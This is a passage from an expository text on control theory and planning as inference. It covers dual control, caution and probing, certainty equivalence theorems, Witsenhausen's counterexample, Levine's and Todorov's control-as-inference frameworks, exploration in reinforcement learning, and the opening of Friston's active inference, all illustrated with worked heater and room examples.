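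Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, distinguish two properties that both hold here. *Separation* means that the best action depends on the data only through the state estimate. *Certainty equivalence* is stronger and means that the best action is the one that would be best if the estimate were exactly right. The term "certainty equivalence" seems to have come from economics, where Herbert Simon and Henri Theil used it in the 1950s. Separation still holds when the noise isn't Gaussian if the system and the sensor are linear, though the best estimator is then no longer a Kalman filter.

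### A heater that might be wired backwards

The cancellation needs a controller that knows what its action does. Suppose instead that

next state = state + b × action

where b is +1 or −1 with equal odds and never changes. The state starts at 10, the controller observes it exactly, and the cost is the squared state after each of five actions. Effort is free.

A certainty-equivalent controller replaces b with its average, 0. In this model, actions have no effect, so the controller never acts. The state stays at 10 and the cost is 5 × 100 = 500. The controller also never learns anything about b, so it would make the same mistake however long it ran.

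A controller that first tries action 1 moves the state to 11 or 9. Either result reveals b, and the second action brings the state to 0, where it stays. The expected cost is (121 + 81)/2 = 101. Guessing b and starting with action −10 is worse, because it brings the state to 0 half the time and to 20 the other half, for an expected cost of 200.

An action of 0.001 would reveal b just as well as an action of 1, at an expected cost of 100.000001. This example has no best probe, because a smaller nonzero action always has a slightly lower expected cost, but at exactly 0 the expected cost jumps to 500.

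A controller has to act to learn what its actions do. It could learn how fast a room cools by leaving the heater off, for example, but it has to use the heater to learn what the heater does. This is one reason Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, treats the part of a model that multiplies the action as the central one. The controller in the heater example already knows the state exactly, but that doesn't tell it the heater's effect. For that it needs a record of earlier actions and their results, and Zhu makes the same point about unknown environments in general.

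### What a probe costs when there is noise

If a random disturbance with variance 1 is added to every step, the controller learns almost nothing from a probe of 0.001 because the noise hides its effect. To learn b reliably, the controller needs an input large enough for its effect to be distinguishable from the noise, but it doesn't know in which direction that input will move the system.

Suppose the controller makes one probe, decides from the state's rise or fall whether b is +1 or −1, and then tries to cancel the state. A wrong decision doubles the deviation to about 20 for one step, at a cost of about 400. Leaving aside the 100 that the first step costs anyway, and the disturbances themselves, the costs are roughly:

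| Size of probe | Cost of the probe | Chance of a wrong decision | Expected cost of a wrong decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 46% | 186 | 186 |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 64 | 65 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 9 | 13 |
| 2.6 | 6.8 | 0.5% | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.003% | 0.01 | 16 |

This is the trade-off between steering and learning that Feldbaum's dual control has to manage.

Uncertainty about b is also a reason to take smaller actions. Suppose the state is at 10 and the controller assigns 80% probability to b = +1 and 20% to b = −1, so the average of b is 0.6. A certainty-equivalent controller divides by this average and chooses −10/0.6 ≈ −16.7. If b is −1, the state goes to 26.7. The expected squared state is 178, compared with 100 if the controller does nothing. The best action for the next step alone is −6, which gives an expected squared state of 64. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of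 Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) calls this tendency *caution*. Probing favours large actions when b is uncertain, and certainty equivalence ignores both effects.

Bar-Shalom and Tse measured what this costs in a two-period problem. The state drifts upward by 3.5 each period, 70% of it carries over to the next period, and b has a variance of 0.5. They averaged the cost of each first action over 10,000 simulated runs. Three of their seven cases were:

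| Average of b | Weight on effort | Certainty-equivalent first action | Its cost | Best first action | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 2.53 | 18.16 | 1.63 | 17.23 |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | 5.30 | 17.18 | 2.46 | 12.50 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 24.10 | 1.67 | 17.60 |

In the first two cases the best action is cautious, meaning smaller than the certainty-equivalent one. The controller learns something about b anyway, because it has to act against the drift. Bar-Shalom and Tse call this accidental learning. In the third case the controller learns nothing by accident, so it has to probe deliberately. Ignoring the uncertainty raises the cost by about 5% in the first case. The best action lowers the cost by 27% in both the second and third cases, through caution in the second and probing in the third.

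Whether a probe is worth making at all depends on how uncertain the controller is. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, strip the problem down to one unknown number θ and the equation

reading = θ × input + noise

If θ has posterior variance P and the noise has variance 1, an input u reduces the variance to P/(1 + Pu²). Starting from P = 1, an input of 0.1 reduces the variance to 0.99, an input of 1 to 0.5, and an input of 3 to 0.1.

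In one of their benchmarks, the ideal input equals θ, the current cost is the squared distance from that ideal, and the future cost is m² + 2P, where m is the posterior mean of θ after the reading and P is the remaining variance. If m starts at 0, the certainty-equivalent input is 0, which gives the controller no information about θ. With an initial P of 1, this is still the best input, because any nonzero input, or probe, raises the expected current cost by at least as much as it lowers the expected future cost. With an initial P of 3, the best input is either 0.82 or −0.82, which lowers the expected total cost from 9 to 7.67. For a small probe of size u, the increase in current cost and the reduction in future cost are both proportional to u², so if the reduction is smaller than the increase, shrinking the probe doesn't help.

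### When a controller can ignore its effect on learning

Two years before their paper on caution, Bar-Shalom and Tse published a theorem about when certainty equivalence holds. As Derpich and Yüksel restate it, the theorem requires linear dynamics with known coefficients, a quadratic cost, and disturbances that have mean zero, are uncorrelated over time and are independent of the sensor noise. The sensor can be any function of the state and the noise, linear or not.

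The control has a *dual effect* of second order if past actions can change the covariance of the estimation error given all the data so far. In one dimension, this covariance is the variance of the posterior. According to the theorem, certainty equivalence is optimal for every choice of cost weights if and only if there is no such effect. In the noisy room, the action cancels out of the error, so there is no dual effect and the separation principle follows.

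The theorem does not cover the backward heater. To treat b as unknown, the controller has to include it in the hidden state. The next state then depends on the product of b and the action, so the dynamics are no longer linear.

The dual effect can also come from the sensor alone. Corva gives an example that matches the noisy room except that the thermometer's error variance is 1 + s², so its readings get worse as the temperature moves away from the target. The initial estimate is 0 with variance 1, and the predicted variance is 2 whether the controller takes action 0 or action 2. After action 0, the thermometer's error variance is about 1, and the reading reduces the variance to 0.67. After action 2, the error variance is about 5, and the reading reduces the variance only to 1.43. These figures are approximate because Corva evaluates the thermometer's noise at the predicted temperature. In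 this room, keeping the temperature at the target also improves the readings, because the thermometer works best there. If it worked best 5 degrees above the target, the controller might benefit from occasionally overheating the room to get a good reading.

Derpich and Yüksel found that one half of the 1974 theorem is wrong, because certainty equivalence can be optimal even when there is a dual effect. In their counterexample, adapted here to a room, the room's deviation from its target starts with mean 0 and variance 1. The controller gets no reading in the first hour. In the second hour, a sensor reports only whether the room is above or below its target.

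The first estimate is 0, so the certainty-equivalent action is 0. By the second hour the variance has grown to 2, and the crude sensor reduces it to 0.73. If the controller had instead heated the room by 10 degrees, the sensor would almost certainly have reported "above", and the variance would have stayed at about 2. The action therefore affects what the controller learns, but the certainty-equivalent action of 0 is also the best one for learning.

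Bar-Shalom and Tse had argued that this kind of agreement was impossible because the certainty-equivalent action changes with the weight on effort, while the best action for learning doesn't. They overlooked the case where the estimate is 0, which makes the certainty-equivalent action 0 whatever the weight.

The original definition of "no dual effect" is also stricter than a designer needs, because it covers every action the controller could take. Derpich and Yüksel give the example of a sensor that is exact within a certain band and noisy outside it. If the disturbances are bounded, a sensible policy keeps the state inside the band, and the noise never matters. Only an unreasonably large action would reveal the dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel prove that certainty equivalence is optimal if the size of the estimation error is the same for all policies in some set that includes the optimal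 policy and the certainty-equivalent one.

Wang and colleagues look at the future cost instead of the estimation error. A reading that lowers the variance P also makes the new posterior mean m less predictable beforehand, which raises the average of m² by the same amount. If the future cost is m² + P, the two changes cancel, so learning doesn't affect the expected future cost even though the input controls how much the controller learns. Learning lowers the expected cost if the future cost is m² + 2P and raises it if the future cost is m² + P/2. The last case can only come from an approximate cost function, since a controller that plans optimally can always ignore what it has learned. Wang and colleagues give an exact test for when the changes cancel, which has the form of the heat equation. The test covers a single decision, and they don't establish that certainty equivalence is optimal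 over a whole run.

### Planning over beliefs

In principle, dynamic programming finds the best dual controller. It treats the posterior as part of the state and works backward from the last step. For every possible posterior, it chooses the action that minimizes current cost plus expected future cost, which depends on the posteriors that the action might lead to. This requires the probabilities of readings that the controller hasn't taken yet. A controller that only updates its estimate of b after each reading doesn't look ahead in this way, which is why the certainty-equivalent controller with b = 0 stays stuck.

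For the backward heater with noise, the posterior is a single number, the probability that b is +1, so a computer could tabulate the best action for each combination of a thousand temperatures and a thousand probabilities. Wang and colleagues' model also needs only two numbers, m and P, but they point out that its backward calculation generally has no closed-form solution.

The table grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Bar-Shalom and Tse mention a problem with three state variables and six unknown parameters. A Gaussian approximation to the posterior over these nine quantities requires 9 averages and 45 variances and covariances. With only ten values for each of these 54 numbers, the table would have 10⁵⁴ entries.

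They therefore approximated the future cost around one planned path, keeping a term for the remaining uncertainty so that the calculation still included the benefit of probing. Their program ran that problem for 20 periods in about 45 seconds on a Univac computer. In the case where b averages 0, the approximation had a cost of 18.70, close to the optimum of 17.60, while the four other methods they compared all chose 0 and had a cost of 24.10. In the first case of the table above, its cost was 17.35, slightly higher than the 17.24 of a simpler method that was cautious but never probed on purpose.

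Some problems have exact solutions if the controller prepares for the worst case instead of the average one. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) solves a many-dimensional version of the backward heater, in which the controller knows neither the sign of its action's effect nor the direction in which the state moves by itself. The controller uses its data to compute a score for each candidate model. If the best score is at least twice the squared size that the state would reach at the next step without control, the controller treats that model as true and applies certainty equivalence. Otherwise it adds a random component to its action. The controller therefore needs more evidence to stop experimenting when the state is far from its target, presumably because a push in the wrong direction does more damage there.

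Rantzer derives a similar policy for single-input systems whose own dynamics are known but whose response to the input is not. This controller also becomes certainty-equivalent once it has enough data. In both problems, then, the need to design estimation and control together is temporary, though it would return if the heater's wiring could change again.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In all these examples, one controller learns from its own actions. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen published a problem with two controllers in which only the state is unknown and every equation is linear, but acting and estimating still can't be separated. *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020) describes it as follows.

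A number x₀ has mean 0 and variance σₓ². The first controller observes x₀ exactly and adds u₁ to it, at a cost of k²u₁². The second controller receives only a noisy reading of the sum x₁ = x₀ + u₁, and subtracts u₂ from x₁ free of charge. Whatever remains is squared and added to the cost:

cost = k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²

The first controller has good information but is penalized for acting, while the second has poor information and can act without penalty. The noise is Gaussian and the penalty is quadratic, so many people would have expected the best control rules to be linear, as they are in the noisy room.

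The standard benchmark has k = 0.2, σₓ = 5 and reading noise with variance 1. If the first controller does nothing, the second controller's best estimate has a mean squared error of 25/26 ≈ 0.96. If the first controller cancels x₀ completely, the control penalty is 0.04 × 25 = 1. Linear rules between these extremes offer almost no improvement, since the best one has a total penalty that is also about 0.96.

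Now suppose the first controller pushes x₀ to +5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The average squared push is 10.1, which adds 0.404 to the cost. Since x₁ can only be 5 or −5, if the second controller reads 4.1, x₁ is almost certainly 5. The second controller then subtracts 5, leaving zero. It picks the wrong value about three times in ten million. The total cost is 0.404, less than half that of the best linear rule.

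A linear rule can't do this because it only stretches or shrinks the range of possible values. Every value in between stays possible, so a reading of 4.1 could have come from 3.5 or 4.6. The two-value rule leaves a wide gap between its values, so the second controller can remove the noise by rounding its reading to the nearer one. The first action therefore both moves the state and signals its position to the second controller.

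More values make the pushes shorter, but the values have to stay far enough apart for the second controller to distinguish them. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) reports that earlier searches got the lowest cost from a seven-step staircase, and that slightly sloped steps did better than level ones. In *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012) found a cost of 0.1669, the lowest known at the time and about a sixth of the best linear cost.

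The difficulty arises because the two controllers have different information. A single controller with a memory could do nothing at the first step, remember x₀ and subtract it at the second, which would reduce the objective function to its minimum of zero. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) notes that a perfect channel between the two controllers also makes linear rules optimal. Corva therefore distinguishes Witsenhausen's problem from the ordinary dual effect, in which a single agent remembers everything it has observed and done. A single agent that forgets between steps would be in the same position as the two controllers.

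The second controller can't interpret its reading without knowing the first controller's rule. If the reading is 4.1, the best estimate is 5 under the two-value rule but 3.9 if the first controller does nothing. A designer can't choose the estimator without knowing the first controller's policy, and the best policy depends on which estimator will be used. This circularity makes the best combination hard to find. Versions of the problem with discrete values and without the Gaussian assumption are NP-complete, so nobody expects to find an efficient general algorithm for them.

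The control theorist John Doyle asked whether Witsenhausen's counterexample was relevant, since real controllers can often communicate and engineers often care more about bounded disturbances than Gaussian ones. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, answer that adding an external channel leaves the main difficulty in place unless the channel is perfect. They also study versions with bounded noise and with an adversary who chooses the disturbance. In both, rules that round the state to fixed values beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor and stay within a constant factor of the optimum for all parameter values.

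Linear rules are optimal when the first controller's effort is penalized heavily enough, and Lu and Li (2026) report the exact threshold in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. For each spread of x₀, there is a critical value of k at or above which the best pair of rules is linear and essentially unique. Below it, every optimal rule for the first controller is non-linear. They also prove that none of these non-linear rules belongs to a broad class that includes everything one could write with finitely many polynomials, exponentials and logarithms. A staircase with seven straight steps is in that class, so it can't be exactly optimal for the benchmark.

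## Planning as probabilistic inference

Optimal policies are usually hard to compute outside linear systems with Gaussian noise. Restating a control problem as an inference problem lets engineers use the good approximate methods statisticians have for hard inference problems. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues, 2021) gives this as one reason for the approach, which is known as *control as inference*. It reverses the direction of Kalman's duality, which solves estimation problems by expressing them as control problems.

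### Success as an observation

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) sets out the standard version. It starts from a *graphical model*, a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and arrows from each quantity to those that depend on it directly. Here the nodes are the state and action in each period, and arrows run from both to the next state. With the transition probabilities added, an agent can use the diagram to predict the results of any series of actions. But the model doesn't yet specify which results are better, so the agent can't use it to choose an action.

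Levine therefore adds an *optimality variable* O for each period. It is 1 if the period is "optimal" and 0 if it isn't, with a probability that depends on the reward r for that period's state and action:

P(O = 1 | state, action) = exp(r)

A reward is a cost with its sign reversed. Rewards have to be zero or negative for exp(r) to be a probability, but subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them ensures this without changing the result. The planner then pretends to have observed O = 1 in every period and computes the posterior over actions. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a whole course of events is proportional to

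(its probability under the transition probabilities) × exp(total reward)

Suppose a room is cold and a controller plans two hours ahead. An hour of heating costs 1 and makes the room comfortable for the rest of the run. Every hour that ends with the room cold costs 2. If nothing is random and all plans are equally likely beforehand, the posterior is:

| Plan | Total reward | exp(total reward) | Posterior probability |
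|---|---|---|---|
| on, off | −1 | 0.368 | 64% |
| on, on | −2 | 0.135 | 24% |
| off, on | −3 | 0.050 | 9% |
| off, off | −4 | 0.018 | 3% |

The lowest-cost plan is the most probable, and each additional unit of cost divides a plan's probability by 2.7. The probability that the first action is "on" is 88%.

### The soft Bellman equation

A full day of hourly on/off choices has about 17 million plans, too many to list for every decision. Control theorists avoid listing them by using the *Bellman equation*, which works backward from the last hour. The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the value of the state that follows. Inference has a similar shortcut, which passes "messages" backward through the graphical model. The message for a state is the probability that every remaining period will be optimal, given that state. Let V be the logarithm of this message, and Q the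 logarithm of the message for a state and action together. Without randomness, and leaving out a constant for the prior over actions,

Q(state, action) = r + V(next state)

V(state) = log Σ exp Q(state, action), summed over the actions

The first line is the same as in the Bellman equation. The second replaces the maximum over actions with a *soft maximum*, which is always somewhat higher than the largest Q.

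In the last hour, a comfortable room has a Q of 0 for "off" and −1 for "on", so its soft maximum is log(1 + 0.368) = 0.31. A cold room has a Q of −1 for "on" and −2 for "off", so its soft maximum is −0.69. An hour earlier, the cold room has a Q of −1 + 0.31 = −0.69 for "on" and −2 − 0.69 = −2.69 for "off". The difference of 2 makes "on" e² = 7.4 times as probable as "off", which gives "on" the same 88% probability.

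A controller that draws its action from this posterior will leave the heater off 12% of the time, although that is never the best plan. Levine shows that the posterior maximizes expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, so some randomness can raise the total. Always choosing the best plan gives a total of −1, because it has no entropy. The posterior has a lower expected reward, −1.51, but its entropy is 0.95 (using natural logarithms instead of bits), for a total of −0.56. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the probability of leaving the heater off falls to about two in a billion. Ordinary control is the limit as this multiplier grows.

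Quadratic costs fit this scheme well because the exponential of a negative square is a bell curve. Suppose the room from the first section is 3 degrees too cold, there are no draughts, and one hour remains. The cost is a² for effort plus the square of the deviation at the end of the hour. Exp(−a²) works like a prior centred on no heating, and the second cost works like a reading of "on target" from an imaginary thermometer. The posterior mean of a is 1.5 degrees, half the deviation, which matches the linear-quadratic regulator's correction one hour before the end. Watson and colleagues describe control as estimating an unknown input from measurements, with targets serving as the measurements.

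### Todorov's duality

In 2008 Emanuel Todorov proposed an exact version of the translation for problems that include chance. According to Doya, Todorov measured the cost of an action by how much it changes what would have happened without it. The *passive dynamics*, p(s′|s), are the transition probabilities when the controller does nothing. The controller may replace them with other probabilities u(s′|s), and pays the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two. This is the average of log(u/p) under u, which is zero if u equals p and grows as they move apart. Each state also has its own cost q(s). The lowest expected total cost from state s onward, v(s), then satisfies

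v(s) = q(s) + min over u of Σ u(s′|s) [ log( u(s′|s) / p(s′|s) ) + v(s′) ]

The minimum makes this equation non-linear. The *logarithmic transformation* v = −log z removes the minimum and gives

z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ p(s′|s) z(s′)

which is linear in z. The same equation appears in *Bayesian smoothing*, the task of estimating past states with the help of later observations. There, β(s) is the probability of the current observation and all later ones, given the current state:

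β(s) = P(observation | s) Σ p(s′|s) β(s′)

The observation likelihood replaces exp(−q), so a state with high cost q corresponds to one that fits the data badly. Unlike Kalman's duality, this one involves no transposes, and the same passive dynamics appear in both problems.

For example, suppose that a room left alone will be cold in an hour with probability 0.8 and comfortable with probability 0.2, and that a cold room has a cost of 3. The values of z are e⁻³ = 0.05 for cold and 1 for comfortable, so their weighted sum is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. The best control raises the probability of comfort to 0.2/0.24 = 0.83. Its total cost is 0.93 for changing the odds plus 0.50 for expected discomfort, or 1.43, which equals −log 0.24. The total would be 2.4 for doing nothing and 1.61 for making comfort certain. If someone who can't see the room gets a reading that is 20 times as likely in a comfortable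 room as in a cold one, her probability that the room is comfortable also rises from 0.2 to 0.83.

Linearity makes it possible to combine solutions for several goals to solve a new one, as Doya mentions. The solution is also the average of exp(−total cost) over runs without control, so a computer can estimate it by simulating such runs. The physicist Bert Kappen developed this idea as *path integral control*. A thousand simulated runs of the room above would include about 200 comfortable ones with weight 1 and 800 cold ones with weight 0.05, for an average near 0.24. If comfort arose without control only once in a million runs, a thousand runs would almost certainly miss it. Sanjoy Mitter and Nigel Newton had connected the same quantities from the estimation side in 2003, when they expressed non-linear estimation as minimizing a cost that included a divergence from the prior.

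In return, the designer can't choose how to penalize actions. The penalty must be the divergence of the controlled dynamics from the passive dynamics, and this may not match the energy an action uses. The controller also can't produce any transition that has probability zero without control, because the divergence would be infinite.

### Conditioning on good luck

Todorov's controller directly chooses the probabilities of the next state. A controller in Levine's graphical model can choose only its action, and chance then determines the next state. For such a controller, conditioning on success can lead to poor choices of action.

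Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 3 with probability 1/4 and −1 otherwise, for an average of 0. Conditioning on optimality gives the safe action a weight of e¹ = 2.72 and the risky action a weight of ¼e³ + ¾e⁻¹ = 5.30, almost all of it from the outcome with reward 3. The posterior probability of the risky action is 5.30/8.02, or 66%.

The arithmetic is correct, but a planner shouldn't be asking this question. Someone who hears that a gamble turned out well should conclude that the gambler was probably lucky. Here, given the risky action and O = 1, the posterior probability of the lucky payoff is 95%, although the true chance is 25%. Choosing the gamble doesn't raise that chance. Levine explains the error as an assumption that the agent can influence the transition probabilities as well as its own actions, with a penalty that depends on how far it moves them.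 Todorov's controller can do this, so the answer would be right for it. It could raise the chance of the lucky payoff to 95% with a divergence penalty of 1.12, leaving an average of 2.79 − 1.12 = 1.67, which is more than the safe action yields.

Draughts cause the same trouble in the room that is 3 degrees too cold. If they have mean 0 and variance 1, the best action is still to heat by 1.5 degrees. But conditioning on success now gives a posterior mean of 0.75 degrees for the heater and 1.5 degrees for the draught. A controller that followed this posterior would do half the heating it should, because a warm draught would help explain the success. (Sequence models conditioned on success are open to the same mistake.)

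Levine's remedy is to hold the transition probabilities fixed. Among all the distributions in which only the policy can vary, the planner looks for the one closest to the over-optimistic posterior. This is a form of *variational inference*, which approximates a difficult distribution with the nearest member of a more manageable family. The two versions treat chance as follows:

Plain conditioning: Q = r + log of the average of exp(V(next state))

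Fixed dynamics: Q = r + average of V(next state)

With fixed dynamics, the risky action has a Q of 0 and the safe one a Q of 1, so the probability of the safe action is e/(e + 1), or 73%. If the designer doubles the rewards to make the policy less random, that probability rises to 88%. Under plain conditioning, doubling the rewards instead raises the probability of the risky action from 66% to 93%. When outcomes are deterministic, larger rewards bring the posterior closer to ordinary control, but here they shift more probability to the worse action.

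Levine concedes that the remedy is "a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from the convenient framework of graphical models. Bayes' rule treats actions and chance outcomes the same way, so the designer has to specify which of the two the controller can choose.

### Which kind of inference planning is

"Planning as inference" can refer to several calculations. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compares them. *Marginal* inference, which Levine uses for entropy-rewarding control, adds up the probabilities of all courses of events. *Maximum a posteriori* (MAP) inference finds the single most probable course. *Marginal MAP* finds the fixed series of actions that does best on average over the random outcomes. In a deterministic world, MAP and marginal MAP both find the best plan.

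Neither MAP nor marginal MAP accounts for a controller that observes the state before it acts. Suppose a room is equally likely to be too warm or too cold at two o'clock, and the controller must then cool or heat it. A controller with a thermometer always succeeds. Marginal MAP considers only actions chosen in advance, as in open-loop control, so it gives a success probability of one half.

A controller could rerun marginal MAP after each reading and so choose the right action at two o'clock, but its earlier decisions would still rely on an underestimate of its later chances of success. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues demonstrated this with a problem in which the agent can accept a penalty to reduce how much it needs to react to its environment. A planner based on marginal MAP accepted the penalty and earned a reward of 0.33, while one that accounted for its own later reactions earned 1.

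"What Type of Inference Is Planning?" concludes that planning is a separate type of inference. Each type maximizes the same term for rewards and transition probabilities plus an entropy term, and only the entropy term differs. In each period, marginal inference counts the joint entropy of the action and the next state. Planning counts H(next state | state, action), which leaves out the randomness of the policy, so the objective no longer favors acting at random. Planning in this sense is also easier to compute than marginal MAP. When the problem has a small set of states and actions, planning can be solved exactly with one backward and one forward pass, whereas marginal MAP is still intractable.

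This type of inference doesn't cure the optimism about luck. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues score a policy by

(1/λ) log of the average of exp(λ × total reward)

where λ sets the appetite for risk. At λ = 1, the risky action above scores log 5.30 = 1.67 and still beats the safe one. At λ = 0.1 it scores 0.16, and as λ approaches 0 the score approaches the true average of 0. Ordinary planning is this limit. A planner therefore has to get two things right, its own ability to react and its attitude to chance, and the older methods can fail at either.

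To see how much the type of inference matters, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated 5,000 small planning problems with different amounts of randomness. In the most random ones, their approximate algorithm outperformed every other type of inference, even those computed exactly. In nearly deterministic problems, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better. The algorithm also clearly outperformed the strongest marginal-MAP planner in two of six domains from a planning competition, the only two with much randomness. The older methods are therefore probably good enough when a machine and its surroundings are predictable.

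### Uncertainty that an action could resolve

In all these examples, the planner knows the transition probabilities and the rewards. *Reinforcement learning* is the study of agents that have to learn them by acting. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue that the standard translation fails for these agents because it leaves out their uncertainty about the probabilities and rewards.

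The simplest problem can be pictured as a row of buttons. The first always pays 1. The second always pays 2 or always pays −2, with equal odds, and the agent doesn't know which. All the others pay 0.999. Pressing the second button once reveals what it pays, so in a long enough run, the best agent presses it first and then keeps to the better of the first two buttons. Compared with an agent that already knew the payoff, it loses nothing if the second button pays 2 and loses 3 once if it pays −2, so its average shortfall is 1.5.

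The standard translation exponentiates the second button's average reward, which is 0. With ten buttons and all rewards multiplied by 5, an agent that draws its action from the posterior presses the second button about once in 1,300 tries. Even at the best possible setting, the agent's expected shortfall grows in proportion to the number of buttons. The certainty-equivalent controller with the backward heater failed in a similar way, because it also replaced an unknown quantity with its average and so never learned the true value.

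O'Donoghue and colleagues' remedy, *K-learning*, averages the exponential over the agent's uncertainty instead of taking the exponential of the average. The second button's weight becomes ½e¹⁰ + ½e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 11,000, against about 148 for each of the others, and the agent presses it 89% of the time. Its expected shortfall is at most 2.2. The same formula overvalued the gamble, but here the optimism is useful. If the button's reward turns out to be −2, the agent finds out at once and never presses it again. The gamble's outcome is drawn afresh every time, so the agent learns nothing from losing.

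In longer problems, the agent also has to be consistent from one step to the next. In *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) describe a chain of states with a reward of either +1 or −1 at the far end. Each step carries a tiny penalty, and the agent can leave at any point. The only sensible plans are to leave immediately or to go all the way. The standard translation makes the agent equally likely to leave or continue at every state, so with ten such choices it reaches the end about once in a thousand attempts.

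Tarbouriech and colleagues replace the exponential of the reward with an actual posterior, the probability that the best policy would reach a given state and take a given action there. An agent one step along the chain is in a state that the best policy would reach only if the reward is +1, so it continues to the end and needs two attempts on average. This posterior is intractable in most problems, so they approximate it by solving an easier optimization problem. *EUBRL* (2025) keeps the optimality variable and adds a second binary variable for uncertainty, so that the agent gives little weight to its reward estimates early on and more as evidence accumulates.

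Much of the framework's practical success stands despite these objections. O'Donoghue and colleagues grant that algorithms based on the standard translation can perform extremely well when finding informative actions is not the main difficulty.

### What the translation needs as input

*Model Predictive Inferential Control of Neural State-Space Models* (Askari, Vaziri and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to self-driving vehicles. The program infers the acceleration and steering angle, using the driving requirements as evidence. A neural network trained on driving data predicts how the vehicle will respond to each input. The paper treats the vehicle as deterministic, so the control and inference problems are exactly equivalent and the difficulty with luck doesn't arise.

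The model of what the actions do is one of two program inputs that come from outside the inference. Control as inference assumes this model from the start, so it can't show that a controller needs one or explain where it comes from. The model also has to give the results of intervening, which driving records supply only if no unrecorded factor influenced both the driver's actions and the vehicle's motion.

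The other input is the reward, which is treated as an observation even though nobody has observed that the drive will be safe and comfortable. The designer sets the strength of this "evidence" by choosing the scale of the rewards, whereas the strength of ordinary evidence is a fact about the world, such as the error variance of a thermometer. In the example above, doubling the scale raised the probability of the safe action from 73% to 88%.

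The same inference program can therefore do both estimation and planning, but the agent has to keep the results apart. When it makes a forecast, it must leave out the optimality variables. The gamble has a 25% chance of paying 3, and an agent that treated the 95% calculated with those variables as a forecast would be thinking wishfully.

### From an equivalence to a theory of agents

One argument in agent foundations, the study of what agents are in general and how they must work, takes the equivalence of inference and planning much further. When an agent interprets observations, it reasons backward from effects to causes, for example from light reaching the eye to an object, and then to whatever produced the object. When it plans, it also reasons backward, from a desired result to what would cause it, and so on until it reaches its own actions. On this view, an idealized agent is a kind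 of mirror that reflects the past on its input side and the future on its output side.

The modest conclusion is that researchers can carry ideas between inference and planning. Inference has to compress many observations into a small model that keeps what matters. Planning might have a matching bottleneck, since an agent can imagine an entire future but can affect it only through a few actions. The ambitious conclusion is that every cognitive function inverts some process in the environment. If so, researchers could learn how minds work by studying the environment, and the main thing missing from agent foundations would be a theory of approximation. The framework's proposer was unsure whether it was a real insight or a probably wrong model.

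The argument relies on turning a utility function into a target distribution by taking exponentials, as Levine does with rewards. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing the *cross-entropy* between what happens and the target, meaning the average of −log(target probability). For example, if two outcomes have utilities 1 and 0, the target gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. An agent that matches the target gets a cross-entropy of 0.58, but one that always brings about the better outcome gets 0.31. Maximizing utility therefore doesn't reproduce the target distribution, whereas exact inference reproduces the posterior. Maximizing utility would match inference only if the objective also rewarded entropy, which it doesn't in most accounts of rational choice.

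When outcomes depend on chance, reasoning backward from a goal also differs from reasoning backward from an observation. The most likely cause of a large payoff from the gamble is luck, which the agent can't control. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues similarly found that planning under chance matches none of the standard types of inference. The correspondence between planning and inference is closest in a deterministic world that the agent already knows.

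Even there, the equivalence concerns problems whose states, action effects and rewards have already been specified. It gives no reason to expect an agent to acquire all of these by inverting processes in its environment. The thermostat has a policy but performs neither calculation. The analogy is a reasonable source of guesses about planning, such as the bottleneck, but each guess needs its own proof.

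The argument's proponent also concedes that a literal mirror is impossible. An agent that inferred every variable in the universe would have to be at least as large as the universe, and it would face an infinite regress in modeling itself. Inverting a process can also be far harder than running it. Cryptographers, for example, use functions that nobody can reverse without a secret key. A critic replied that agents rarely need an exact inverse, since they can act on a rough one and correct course as they go.

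## Active inference: one quantity for perception and action

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that perception and action both reduce the same quantity. His *free energy principle* starts from the fact that living things persist by avoiding conditions that are unusual for their kind. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a fish, which is nearly always in water and breaks down if it stays out for long. An organism can't directly calculate how improbable its sensory data are, so according to the principle it minimizes a substitute that it can compute, the free energy. The theory's account of behaviour is called *active inference*.

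The term "free energy" comes from thermodynamics, but *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) explains that the quantities share the name mainly because their formulas have the same form, an energy minus an entropy.

### Variational free energy

An agent's *generative model*, p(s, o), gives the joint probability of each state s and observation o. Let q(s) be the probabilities that the agent currently assigns to the states. Its *variational free energy* is

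F = average over q of log( q(s) / p(s, o) )

Since p(s, o) = p(s | o) p(o), this equals

F = divergence of q(s) from the posterior p(s | o) − log p(o)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the agent's belief equals the posterior. The second, −log p(o), is the *surprise* of the observation, which is large when the observation is improbable under the model. Perception changes only q, so it can reduce the divergence but not the surprise. Action changes o, so it can reduce the surprise as well.

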